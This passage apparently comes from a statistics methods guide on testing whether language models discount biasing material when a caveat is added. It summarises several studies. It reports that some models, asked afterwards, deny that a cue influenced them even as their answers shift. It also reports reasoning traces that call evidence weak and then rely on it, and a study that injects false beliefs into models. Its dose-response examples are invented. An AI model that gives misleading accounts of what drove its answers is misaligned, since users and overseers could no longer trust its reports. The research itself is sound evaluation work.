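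Suppose a model gives "late" a probability of 0.79 when the prompt describes the tracking service as 90% accurate and 0.39 when the prompt describes it as 60% accurate, which is exactly the warranted shift. The tester then deletes the report from both prompts but keeps the sentence about accuracy. The model should now give 0.30 both times. If it gives 0.30 with the 90% figure and 0.07 with the 60% figure, the caveat has lowered the log-odds of "late" by 1.79 with or without a report. The model has become less likely to say "late" but hasn't discounted the report, which still adds 2.20 to the log-odds, the right amount for a service that is 90% accurate.

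### Four prompts instead of two

To catch this, the tester needs a two-by-two design that varies whether the prompt includes the biasing material (here the report) and whether it includes the caveat. The table shows the probability of "late" for the model above and for one that handles the caveat correctly.

| Prompt | No report | Report | Log-odds the report adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% figure, either model | 0.30 | 0.79 | +2.20 |
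| 60% figure, correct model | 0.30 | 0.39 | +0.41 |
| 60% figure, reluctant model | 0.07 | 0.39 | +2.20 |

Write Y(m, c) for the log-odds of the answer, where m is 1 if the material is in the prompt and 0 if not, and c does the same for the caveat. The quantity to estimate is the difference of differences,

D = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)].

The first bracket is the effect of the material with the caveat, and the second is its effect without the caveat. D is −1.79 for the correct model and 0 for the reluctant one. Regrouping the terms gives [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] − [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)], so comparing only the two prompts that contain the material gives D only if the caveat has no effect when the material is absent.

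Economists use the same calculation to compare, for example, two regions before and after a new law, but they must assume the regions would otherwise have changed in parallel. A tester can run every prompt on the same task and model, which removes most of that worry. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument for a test of how users' biased remarks affect a model, with a neutral remark as the untreated baseline.

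The size of the report's effect still depends on the scale. The report raises the reluctant model's answer by 49 percentage points with the 90% figure (from 0.30 to 0.79) and by 32 with the 60% figure (from 0.07 to 0.39). The effect seems to shrink by a third in percentage points, but it doesn't change in log-odds. The same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1, so a caveat that pushes every answer toward one end tends to shrink effects measured in points.

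The design also needs more sampled replies. With 200 replies per prompt and probabilities near 0.5, the standard error of D in probability terms is about 0.07, twice that of a single prompt. To match the precision of the two-prompt comparison, the tester needs twice as many replies per prompt, or four times as many in total.

The caveat also has to make sense when the material is missing. "The report above is unreliable" refers to nothing if there is no report above, and that alone may change the model's answer. The tester can word the caveat generally ("reports from this service are often wrong") or put in a harmless report about another shipment. Instructions to ignore a specific fact are harder to test this way, because they often have to name the fact, which puts it in the prompt even when the material is missing.

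Tests of warnings often leave out a prompt that has the warning but not the material it warns about. Guo and colleagues compared their distrust warning with a prompt that had neither hint nor warning, so they can't tell whether the models discounted the hint or the warning changed their answers in general. Nearly all the suggested options in that experiment were wrong, so a warning that merely made the models more careful would have lowered the log-odds of those options even without a hint.

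The results help a little to distinguish discounting from a general change, which should reduce every hint's effect by the same amount. In Qwen, the warning removed about half of each hint's effect, so it took more off the professor's hint than off the dog's weaker one, which looks more like discounting. In Gemma, it reduced the two effects by 1.54 and 1.55, as a general change would, but the hints were about equally strong in that model, so a proportional discount would have looked much the same.

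### Passages that shouldn't decide anything

*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, September 2026) makes the most thorough use of these comparisons. It studies what it calls passive exposure, in which models read a document just before a decision without being asked to agree with it or use it. The study compares their answers with those they give to the same task without the document.

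The main experiment has 24 everyday decisions at organisations, each with a more and a less cautious option. In one, an arts centre has a new way of folding greeting cards and can try it on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. The negative passage for this task is an insurer's digest of industrial records in which new procedures failed after a good start, while in the positive passage the new procedures kept working. Both passages state that the records aren't recommendations for any particular workplace.

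Without a passage, the eight models chose the less cautious option 43% of the time on average. Negative passages lowered that rate by 25 percentage points and positive ones raised it by 25. GPT-5.6 Sol shifted the most, falling from 50.5% to 0.5% after negative passages. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 41% to under 1% after negative passages and to 83% after positive ones. The five open-weight models moved less, falling 14 points on average after negative passages and rising 22 after positive ones, though Zheng and colleagues sampled the closed models through different interfaces.

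Some shift may be warranted here. A record of new procedures failing elsewhere is weak evidence about new procedures in general, and someone with no strong view on folding cards might reasonably let it decide their answer. A shift of 50 points is hard to justify with such weak evidence, but the tasks have no correct answer to measure it against.

Zheng and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments on the open-weight models, using questions that do have correct answers. In 24 shopping tasks, the model had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. In one task, the shopper needs a charger of at least 65 watts and can choose a 65-watt charger at A$49 or a 60-watt charger at A$44. Before the task, the model read three reviews of one of the chargers, which covered only things like the packaging, the labels and the tone of customer service. When the reviews criticised the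 right product or praised the wrong one, the average probability of the wrong choice rose from 9% to 20%. The rise was 13.5 points when the wrong product failed a requirement, as the 60-watt charger does, and 8.1 points when it met every requirement but cost more.

Reviews of the wrong product raised its probability by 19 points when they praised it and by 17 points when they criticized it. Having any text about a product in the prompt seems to have made the models choose it.

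The other experiment used nine false claims about wind energy, such as that gearbox oil needs changing every 500 hours. After the models read passages about unrelated activities, their average probability of accepting a false claim rose from 14% to 28%, while acceptance of true statements on the same subjects stayed at 89%. However, the passage that Zheng and colleagues print for the oil claim is about a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent complete changes of fluid. It contains no facts about wind turbines, but it resembles the false claim, so the models may have been drawing a bad analogy rather than becoming more gullible in general.

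### Neutral text, reversed versions and formats

Adding text to a prompt can change the answer, whatever the text is about. Researchers can measure how much of an effect comes from raising the topic by adding a passage on the same topic that takes no side, and how much comes from the extra text itself by adding a passage on another topic. Zheng and colleagues used both kinds of passage in an experiment with real Reddit opinions on housing, energy and working from home.

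Neutral text about workplaces raised the preference for remote work by 8 points (95% interval −2 to 17), so the choice of baseline changed which opinions appeared stronger. Compared with no text, opinions in favour of remote work raised the preference by 20 points and opinions in favour of the office lowered it by 8. Compared with the neutral text, the figures were 12 and 16. The gap between the two opinion conditions was 28 points with either baseline, because subtracting one effect from the other cancels the baseline.

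The caveat also needs a neutral counterpart, such as a sentence of similar length about how the shop packs its goods. A related control, the paraphrase baseline, measures how much answers vary when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

A reversed caveat has the same form as the original caveat but gives the opposite advice. The 90% and 60% figures for the tracking service are one such pair. *CogBias* (2026) uses a verbal pair. It tells the model in one prompt that demographic information often provides useful cues about people, and in the other that this information doesn't reliably predict what an individual will do. Both prompts contain an instruction about the same habit of thought, so the mere presence of an instruction can't explain a difference between the answers.

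Guo and colleagues ran a graded version of this, with nine stated accuracies from 0% to 100%. In both Qwen and Gemma, a predictor described as 1% accurate moved the answer toward its pick more than one described as 5% accurate. Even a predictor described as 0% accurate raised the log-odds of the option it picked, by 2.0 in Qwen and 1.7 in Gemma, although its pick rules that option out. When the prompt instead included a professor's opinion that the answer is *not* that option, the log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models can respond to a plain "not", but they don't treat a pick with 0% accuracy as equivalent.

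The tester can also reverse the biasing material. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran each choice without a cue, with a cue toward option A, and with the matching cue toward option B. They used five model families and three question sets, including one about which of two groups of people to save. Most cues were single sentences, such as "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups. On average, the cues moved the choice rates by 12 to 18 points, depending on the question set, compared with 1 to 2.5 points when the researchers reran the prompts without a cue.

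If Y₀, Y₊ and Y₋ are the log-odds of an option without a cue, with a cue toward it and with a cue away from it, then

effect of direction = (Y₊ − Y₋)/2

effect common to both cues = (Y₊ + Y₋)/2 − Y₀.

In a small pilot, Blandfort and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which of two groups of patients to treat first, those arriving by private ambulance or those arriving on foot from a bus terminal. It chose the patients on foot 47% of the time. That rate rose to 81% when the prompt added that the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat them first, and to 88% when it said the chief preferred the ambulance patients. The effect common to both cues is 1.84 in log-odds and the effect of direction is −0.27. The model's choice therefore depended on the mention of a preference and hardly at all on what the preference was, although the first cue alone would have suggested obedience.

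Neither kind of reversal can substitute for a prompt that leaves the material out. In the shopping tasks, comparing praise with criticism would have shown an effect of only about 2 points and missed the 17-to-19-point effect of reading any review of the wrong product.

Another check is to replace the cue with an irrelevant sentence that has the same grammar. Blandfort and colleagues replaced a survey about which group people preferred to save with one about which group listens to more jazz. In most models, the original cues moved the log-odds at least twice as much as the irrelevant ones. In Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, the jazz survey moved them more (2.9, compared with 1.6 for the original).

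The format of the question can matter as much as anything else in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues repeated the decision tasks in six formats, which varied the brackets around the labels and whether and where the prompt told the model to give only a letter. Among the open-weight models, the average effect of negative passages ranged from −8 to −24 points across the formats, and in Gemma the effect changed direction between some formats. Swapping the order of the two options also changed the average effects. Two testers who each used only one format and one order could have reported effects that differed by a factor of three for the same models and passages.

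### A smaller effect from a moved baseline

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether a reminder would help. On the decision tasks, they added the sentence "When using external information, evaluate it critically" to either the system message, where developers put standing instructions, or the user's message. They also gave the reminder without a passage, which completes the two-by-two design.

With the reminder, negative passages lowered the rate of less cautious choices by 8.9 points instead of 14.1, an effect about 37% smaller. Positive passages raised the rate by 22.9 points instead of 21.5, so the reminder did not weaken their effect. From these figures alone, the reminder appears to give partial protection, and only against negative passages.

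The study's appendix gives the effects and the rates without a passage, averaged over the five open-weight models. From these, readers can calculate the rate in each cell.

| Less cautious choices | No passage | Negative passage | Positive passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 42.7% | 28.6% | 64.2% |
| With the reminder | 34.2% | 25.4% | 57.1% |
| Change (points) | −8.5 | −3.2 | −7.1 |

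The reminder made the models more cautious in all three columns. If it had only stopped them from using the negative passages, the rate in that column would have risen from 28.6% to 42.7%, the original unexposed rate. Instead, it fell to 25.4%. The gap between exposed and unexposed answers narrowed only because the unexposed rate fell more. Zheng and colleagues call the risk of misreading such a result "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness".

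The more favourable reading could be right, because a model told to be critical may have good reason to be more cautious. In that case, 34.2% is the right reference, and the passages did pull the answers less far from it. Zheng and colleagues don't deny that the gap shrank; their argument is about how to interpret it.

The positive passages count against the favourable reading, though, because a model that had learned to discount outside material should discount it in both directions. The distance between the two exposed rates is a better measure here, since it doesn't depend on the unexposed rate. That distance fell from 35.6 points to 31.7, or by 11%, which is much less than 37%.

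Some of the apparent protection may come from overlap between the reminder and the negative passages. If the reminder has already moved the model to the cautious option on a task, a negative passage can't move it further, while a positive passage can move it back. This would explain a smaller negative effect and a slightly larger positive one without any change in how the models use the passages. The compression of probabilities near zero explains only a little of the drop in the negative effect, which still shrinks by about 31% in log-odds calculated from the average rates.

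The results by placement are consistent with this. The reminder reduced the negative effect by 7.3 points and lowered the unexposed rate by 12.3 points when it was in the user's message, compared with 3.2 and 4.6 points when it was in the system message. Across the five models, the reduction was also largest where the unexposed rate fell most. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unexposed rate is used to calculate both quantities, so chance errors in measuring it would produce some of the same pattern. Stronger evidence is that the rate after negative passages fell in all five models, so the reminder did not bring it back toward the original unexposed rate in any of them.

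The reduction is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 9.8 points, but after correction for the six comparisons Zheng and colleagues made, the p-value is 0.067, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

They also tested a reminder to "remain objective" on the Reddit tasks, this time measuring the distance between opposing opinions directly. The distance fell by 15% to 20%, from 55.5 to 46.5 points for housing, from 39.9 to 32.1 for energy and from 27.8 to 23.7 for work. A shift in the baseline can't produce this result in the same way, so the reminder seems to have had a small but real effect.

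### More sceptical or better at telling apart

When the questions have correct answers, signal detection theory offers another way to spot a moved baseline. It separates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart from how readily they answer "yes". *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

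d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse. As the paper's title suggests, system prompts mostly affected c. A prompt that makes a model refuse more of everything will improve its score on unsafe requests, and only the safe requests show what that cost.

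The same formulas apply to the wind-energy statements, with H as the acceptance rate for true statements and F as the rate for false ones. Based on the average probabilities, d′ falls from 2.3 without a passage to 1.8 with one, and c falls from −0.06 to −0.32. So the passages made the models more biased toward accepting statements and worse at telling true from false. A caveat would have to raise d′ to restore the models' ability to tell true from false. If it raised only c, the models would reject more false statements but also more true ones.

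*Beyond Belief* (2026) found that warnings and similar measures against misinformation often make a model more sceptical without making it better at telling true items from false ones. It measures this discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model rates a random true item above a random false one. In Llama-3.1-8B, three of the measures, one of them an unrelated message, raised scepticism (c) by about 0.3 but changed the AUC by less than 0.005. In Gemma-2-27B, however, a plain forewarning raised the AUC by 0.06. A warning can therefore improve discrimination, but a tester has to measure that separately from scepticism.

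### What models write about the material

Reading a model's reasoning trace seems to let the tester skip the other prompts. If the model writes there that a passage is weak evidence, perhaps it has discounted the passage.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without a chain of thought. Reasoning made the model more responsive to the passages. The effect of positive passages rose from 31 to 55 points. The effect of negative ones went from −24 to −30, but that change could be due to chance. They then read 48 of the model's reasoning traces, one for each of the 24 tasks under each kind of passage. In every trace, the model used the passage to support its recommendation. In 25 of them, it first stated a limit on the evidence, such as that cases vary or that the passage showed only a correlation.

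In one task, the model had to decide whether to publish a caption sheet after one proofread or get a second. The prompt included a passage about small publications where one proofread had been enough. The model wrote that the passage "doesn't enforce a strict rule but suggests a correlation", then cited it as the reason to publish. In another trace, it stated that the arts centre belonged to the same system as the organisations in the passage, though nothing in the prompt supports this.

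These traces illustrate echoing well, but they can't show how often it happens or what caused the choices. Zheng and colleagues had already inspected this set and didn't draw it at random. The model that invented the link to the arts centre chose the cautious option, but it made the same choice in the matching run without a passage, so the passage may have supplied only the justification. In one trace, the model recommended one option but its recorded answer was the other.

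Another reason not to treat the 25 traces as failures is that a careful person can also call evidence weak and then let it settle a close decision. To show that stating the limits had no effect, a tester would have to compare how far the choices moved in runs with such a statement and runs without one.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) changed the prompt and counted choices in *Standing, Not Truth*, which makes their example easier to interpret. Their agents had to pick a software package, and one publisher's description contained a false claim about a competitor. Presenting each description as the publisher's own statement did not change the agents' choices. They repeated the attribution but still chose that publisher's package in all 72 cases.

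Blandfort and colleagues compared reasoning with behaviour on a larger scale, and their result seems at first to suggest the opposite. They had another model label each reasoning trace by how it treated the cue, such as following it, rejecting it or not mentioning it. For each pair of groups, they took the most common label and measured how far the choices had moved in the cue's direction. The effects were comparatively large where the reasoning most often followed the cue, but the median effect was zero where it most often argued against the cue.

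This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 48 traces. A caveat may work when the model rejects the material in its reasoning, as it does when it argues against a cue, but do little when the model only notes the material's limits.

However, the median of zero only weakly supports that idea. Each effect is based on about eight replies with the cue and eight without, so the smallest measurable change is about 12 points. Without a cue, the models mostly chose to save the larger group, and when one choice is much more likely than the other, a cue can shift the probabilities without changing any of eight replies. Models may also argue against a cue more readily when they already strongly favored one option. Large effects in opposite directions could also balance to give a median of zero.

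Of the statistically significant effects, 18% on the questions about saving lives and 10.5% on a test of social bias went against the cue. Blandfort and colleagues asked the models afterwards whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the runs from these backfiring conditions, the model correctly identified the cue and denied that it had affected the choice. A model can therefore deny that a cue affected it while its answers shift away from the cue. A caveat about an unreliable source could also backfire if the model treats the source's report as evidence for the opposite.

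The final answer can contain an echo as well. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, gave reasoning models a false belief about what the user had asked them to write about, and tested whether a warning would correct it. Without a warning, 99% of the answers were on the wrong topic. With one, up to 13% covered both topics, but only 3% or 4% dropped the wrong one, even when the warning named the right one. The belief didn't come from the prompt, and the same kind of warning did work when Ou put the wrong request in ordinary text, so these figures probably understate how well warnings work on material that a model has read. The results also depend heavily on the scoring. If every answer that included the right topic counted as a success, the most successful warning would have a success rate of 17% instead of 4%.

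## Testing whether a shift exceeds ordinary sensitivity to wording

Suppose the 60% figure lowers a model's probability of "late" from 0.79 to 0.74. The fall could be a weak response to the caveat or ordinary sensitivity to wording, since almost any edit to a prompt moves the answers a little. *Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya, Priebe and Helm, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, asked whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, answered yes 87.0% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the name was written "R.A. Fisher". Adding two full stops raised the log-odds by 1.00, more than half the shift that the tracking caveat warrants.

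*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) also reports that the template around a question affects a model's raw scores more than the question itself does, and *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites research in which equivalent wordings changed performance by up to 45%. However, *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to the scoring, for example to rules that reject correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. Such rules can't explain the Fisher result, where the answers were a plain yes or no. But the size of the wording effect does depend on how the model's output is measured, so a tester should measure it the same way as the caveat's effect.

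To establish a paraphrase baseline, the tester rewords the prompt without changing its meaning and records how far the answers move. The tester then checks whether the caveat moves them further.

### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much this comparison can change a conclusion. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, leaving out those where the patient's gender matters clinically. They then swapped every gendered word and calculated the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's chosen answer changes. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a flip rate of 14.9% after the gender swap, and 14.1% when GPT-5.2 instead reworded one random sentence in each question. The difference is about seven questions and could easily be chance (p = 0.27), although the 14.9% alone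 would look like a serious gender bias.

A 70-billion-parameter model flipped less often, on 7.4% of the questions after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, and this time the difference was significant (p = 0.04). Gender does seem to affect the larger model, but counting all 68 flips after the gender swap would overstate the effect, because that is only about 13 more than paraphrasing produced.

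Changing a patient's gender in a prompt also changes the wording, and a model may respond to either. Epidemiologists call this a compound treatment because it combines the factor of interest with whatever conveys it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting breastfeeding. Some mothers who start will stop within three months, some will supplement with other milk, and some will use a bottle, so "the effect of starting" on a baby's weight is a single quantity only if every version of the treatment leads to the same outcome. This assumption is called treatment variation irrelevance. According to *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, all studies violate it to some extent, since what researchers manipulate is never exactly what they intend.

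A model may shift by different amounts for two caveats that state the same fact, such as "The service is right 60% of the time" and "The service is wrong four times in ten." Yang, Levy and colleagues list three remedies from the causal literature: define the edit so narrowly that its versions no longer differ, try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect across versions. They use the third, with paraphrases to measure how much change the wording alone could cause. It would also be easy to try many versions of a caveat. If the shift appears with only one of ten wordings, it probably isn't a response to the service's accuracy.

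The paraphrase also has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. When GPT-5.2 reworded 5% of the tokens in patient descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to 6% of one set of triage questions. When GPT-5.2 reworded 60%, the model changed its answer to 14%. Yang, Levy and colleagues therefore require each paraphrase to change the same share of tokens as the targeted edit, to within half a percentage point, and give the paraphrasing model up to 50 attempts. To match a one-word gender swap, for example, a paraphrase changes "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache".

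Matching paraphrases to an edit by the amount of text changed works well for small edits and badly for large ones. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the tolerance, and the rest changed too little. A caveat that replaces "90%" with "60%" changes about one token, which is easy to match. A warning sentence can make up a fifth of a short prompt, so a neutral sentence of the same length may be a fairer comparison than a heavily reworded prompt.

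### Flips, divergences and signed shifts

When there are two possible answers, a flip rate counts a change only if it moves an answer's probability across 0.5, so it includes a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 but not one from 0.95 to 0.55.

Two other measures use the probabilities themselves. If P is the answer distribution before the edit and Q the one after it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) ln(P(k)/Q(k)), summed over the possible answers k.

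It is zero when the distributions are the same, has no upper limit, and usually changes if P and Q trade places. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes that asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1.

Neither divergence has a sign. For direction, Yang, Levy and colleagues make the edit both ways, on different items, and fit the regression

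Δ = βd + ε,

where Δ is the edited prompt's log-odds minus the baseline's, d is +1 or −1 according to the direction of the edit, and ε is the remaining variation. With equal numbers of edits in each direction, β is half the difference between the two average shifts, like the effect of direction in the tests with reversed cues. To use this for the tracking service, a tester would change 90% to 60% in half of the questions (d = −1) and 60% to 90% in the other half (d = +1). A model that takes the figure fully into account gives β = 1.79, and a model that only echoes it gives a β near 0.

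Here is how the measures treat the fall from 0.79 to 0.74, next to the warranted fall to 0.39.

| Measure | 0.79 to 0.74 | 0.79 to 0.39 | Observed as a share of warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | no | yes | none |
| Total variation distance | 0.05 | 0.40 | 12.5% |
| KL divergence | 0.0068 | 0.33 | 2% |
| JSD (base 2) | 0.0025 | 0.12 | 2% |
| Shift in log-odds | −0.28 | −1.79 | 16% |

The divergences give the smallest share because they grow with the square of the shift. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p and a small log-odds shift s, the KL divergence is roughly ½p(1−p)s². Divergences are good for detecting that something changed, but log-odds are better for measuring what fraction of the caveat the model took into account. In log-odds, that fraction is −0.28/−1.79, or about 16%.

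Flip rates can miss substantial shifts in log-odds. Yang, Levy and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 people in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. Yet changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit (β = −0.49). In Qwen3-8B, β was −0.52.

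A shift of half a unit in the log-odds would take an undecided model from 50% to 38%. But the log-odds in this task had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so very few answers were close enough to the boundary to flip. If the log-odds were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 17.5, a shift of 0.5 would flip only about 1% of answers. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, Qwen3-8B's flip rate no longer differed significantly from the paraphrase baseline (p = 0.09), although β was as clear as before. The bias would matter more in a task where more answers were near the boundary.

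### Five of 120

Yang, Levy and colleagues also re-examined MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. It has 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they need resources such as laboratory tests. The edits swap or remove the patient's gender, add uncertain phrases such as "maybe" and "I think", or add colourful language such as exclamations and "really".

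The researchers tested 12 hypotheses with each of five measures on two Llama 3.1 models, making 120 comparisons against matched paraphrases. Because so many tests would produce false alarms at the usual threshold of 0.05, they divided it by 12 (a Bonferroni correction for the hypotheses within each measure and model). Five comparisons met this stricter threshold, all for colourful language in the 8B model. None of the comparisons for gender edits met it.

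A less demanding baseline adds the irrelevant sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before the description instead of paraphrasing it. In the 8B model, uncertain language flipped answers about managing at home 12 percentage points more often than this sentence did, but no more often than a matched paraphrase. Without the matched paraphrase, the uncertain language would look more meaningful because it is the larger edit.

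The paraphrase baseline is useful only if a real effect can exceed it, so the study included two controls. The positive control swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?". The answers flipped in 87% of cases in the 8B model and 96% in the 70B model, far above the baseline. The negative control made the patient a year older, asked the same question, and found almost no effect. One of the five measures in the 8B model just passed the uncorrected threshold, at p = 0.046. In simulations with no real effect, the tests gave a false positive 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

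A caveat test can use both kinds of control. A good positive control is a question that the model can answer by copying from the prompt, such as "How accurate is the tracking service?" If the caveat doesn't change even this answer more than a paraphrase would, something is wrong with the test. For a negative control, the tester could change the shipment's reference number. The positive control is easy to pass, though, so passing it doesn't show that the test can detect a moderate effect. The Bias in Bios result is better evidence of that.

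### A significant shift that is far too small

To judge the fall from 0.79 to 0.74, a tester needs paraphrase shifts to compare it with. The following ones are invented. Suppose ten rewordings of the 90% prompt, each about as small as the change from 90% to 60%, move the log-odds of "late" by

+0.31, −0.22, +0.05, −0.35, +0.12, −0.08, +0.27, −0.15, −0.41 and +0.19.

The caveat shifted the log-odds by −0.28. Two of the ten rewordings lowered the log-odds by more than that, and one raised them by more than that, so on this question the caveat's effect can't be distinguished from the effect of rewording. A full response to the caveat would have been distinguishable from rewording, because the warranted shift of −1.79 is more than four times the size of the largest shift from rewording.

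But one question is a weak test. Suppose the tester writes 100 questions about different shops and shipments, all with a warranted shift of −1.79. In this example, whose numbers are also invented, the caveat lowers the log-odds by 0.28 on average, and one paraphrase per question shifts them by zero on average. Both kinds of shift vary across questions with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error of the average difference between the two shifts is √(0.25² + 0.25²)/√100, or about 0.035. The difference of −0.28 is therefore eight standard errors from zero, and its 95% interval runs from −0.35 to −0.21.

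So the model responds to the caveat, beyond reasonable doubt, but only by between 12% and 20% of what it should. A paper could truthfully report p < 0.001 for this caveat, but a user who relied on the answers would hardly benefit. Answering 0.74 has an expected Brier score of 0.36, which is only slightly better than the 0.40 for ignoring the caveat and worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

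The tester therefore tests two hypotheses, that the caveat causes no larger shift than a paraphrase does and that it causes the full warranted shift. The data in this example rule out both. Reporting the shift as a fraction of the warranted shift, with its interval, is more informative than reporting either p-value.

### When the model returns only text

Without token probabilities, the tester has only samples, and some of the difference between two sets of samples is due to chance. A permutation test measures how much. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) developed one for free text in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. A permutation test for yes-or-no answers takes four steps.

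1. Draw the same number of replies to each prompt and read an answer off each reply. Say that 158 of 200 answers are "yes" with the 90% figure and 148 of 200 with the 60% figure.
2. Calculate a statistic, here the difference of 10 "yes" answers.
3. Pool all 400 answers, deal them at random into two groups of 200, and calculate the difference again. Do this B times, for example 9,999.
4. Count the shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as the real one, in either direction. The p-value is (1 + count)/(1 + B).

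For these numbers the p-value is about 0.29, which is far from significant. With 2,000 replies per prompt and the same two proportions, it would be about 0.0002, even though the caveat would be no more effective.

The added 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the shuffles. *Exact testing with random permutations* proves that, under suitable conditions, this formula gives an exact p-value, and *How do my distributions differ?* notes that it keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen threshold. The added 1 also keeps the p-value above zero. If none of 999 shuffles matches the real difference, the p-value is 0.001.

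The test assumes exchangeability, which means that if the two prompts produce the same distribution of answers, it makes no difference which group an answer is in. This assumption requires independent replies from an unchanging model. If the tester collected all the 90% replies on Monday and all the 60% replies on Friday, and the company updated the model in between, any effect of the update would look like an effect of the caveat. Alternating between the two prompts avoids this. With several questions, the tester should shuffle answers only within each question, as *Don't Change My View* (2025) does in a similar test for system prompts.

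For longer replies, Rauba and colleagues convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measure how similar the replies to the original prompt are to one another, and compare that with how similar they are to the replies to the edited prompt. They shuffle the replies rather than the similarity scores, because scores that share a reply are correlated. An earlier version of the method, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), assumed the scores were exchangeable.

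In a caveat test, the tester has to extract the answers first instead of using whole replies in this way, because whole replies also differ in meaning when a model only repeats the caveat.

A divergence estimated from samples is above zero even for two identical prompts, since two samples are rarely identical. With 200 yes-or-no answers per prompt, chance gives an average JSD of about 0.002, nearly as much as the true JSD of 0.0025 between probabilities of 0.79 and 0.74. The shuffles show how much of the estimate to expect from chance. When Rauba and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a doctor, a nurse or one of two other medical roles while answering a health question, the measured divergence was 0.20 to 0.25, but the replies didn't change significantly. For a comedian, the divergence was 0.32 and highly significant.

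Exceeding sampling noise is still much easier than exceeding the effect of a paraphrase. Yang, Levy and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt on the MedPerturb questions and ran a permutation test for each combination of edit, question and model. Of the 24 combinations, 14 exceeded sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 failed the paraphrase baseline. Some may have failed because the two tests used different statistics and the paraphrase test is stricter. Even so, a permutation test comparing prompts with and without a caveat can only show that their effects differ, and such a difference can mean little, as the Fisher example shows.

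### Widening the null hypothesis

An ordinary test of the Fisher prompts has the null hypothesis that both give the same probability of "yes". This is false, so the test will reject it given enough samples. One response, from Acharyya and colleagues, is to test a composite null instead, under which the new prompt's probability lies within the range that irrelevant rewordings of the old prompt produce.

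The tester collects m rewordings, samples r replies to each, and estimates a probability p̂ⱼ for each rewording j. With p̂′ as the estimate for the new prompt, the test statistic is the distance to the nearest reworded one:

T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|, over all j from 1 to m.

The tester rejects the null if T exceeds a threshold ε. More rewordings cover the range better, but they also make it more likely that one poor estimate will land near p̂′ by chance and hide a real effect. The number of replies per rewording therefore has to grow faster than m².

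In the experiment, the null set contained variants of Fisher's name, title and job description. The test rarely flagged "R.A. Fisher", but it detected the change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" and, with enough samples, the subtler change to "geneticist". A guaranteed false-positive rate below 10% required two million replies. The whole experiment used about 20 million replies from a small model, which cost roughly $200 and took roughly 100 hours on one graphics processor. It would be prohibitively expensive with a large reasoning model.

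Much of that cost goes into estimating probabilities that an open-weight model reports directly. If the probabilities are known and the rewordings spread evenly over a range from a to b, the number needed for a false-positive rate α is

m ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε/(b − a)).

The ten invented shifts above correspond to probabilities between 0.71 and 0.84. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, seven rewordings would be enough. The Fisher rewordings didn't quite satisfy the assumption of an even spread.

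The tracking caveat fails this test. Its 0.74 lies inside the range, only about 0.01 from the nearest rewording, and extra samples would not change that. The correct answer, 0.39, lies far outside. The caveat's failure is consistent with the clear effect of the same size found in the test on 100 questions, because the two tests measure different things. The composite null is suited to a single important prompt, where the tester wants to know whether the caveat matters more than the choice of words. The test across many questions can detect a small effect that always goes in the same direction, even if the effects of wording hide it on each question separately.

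### Maps of prompt shifts

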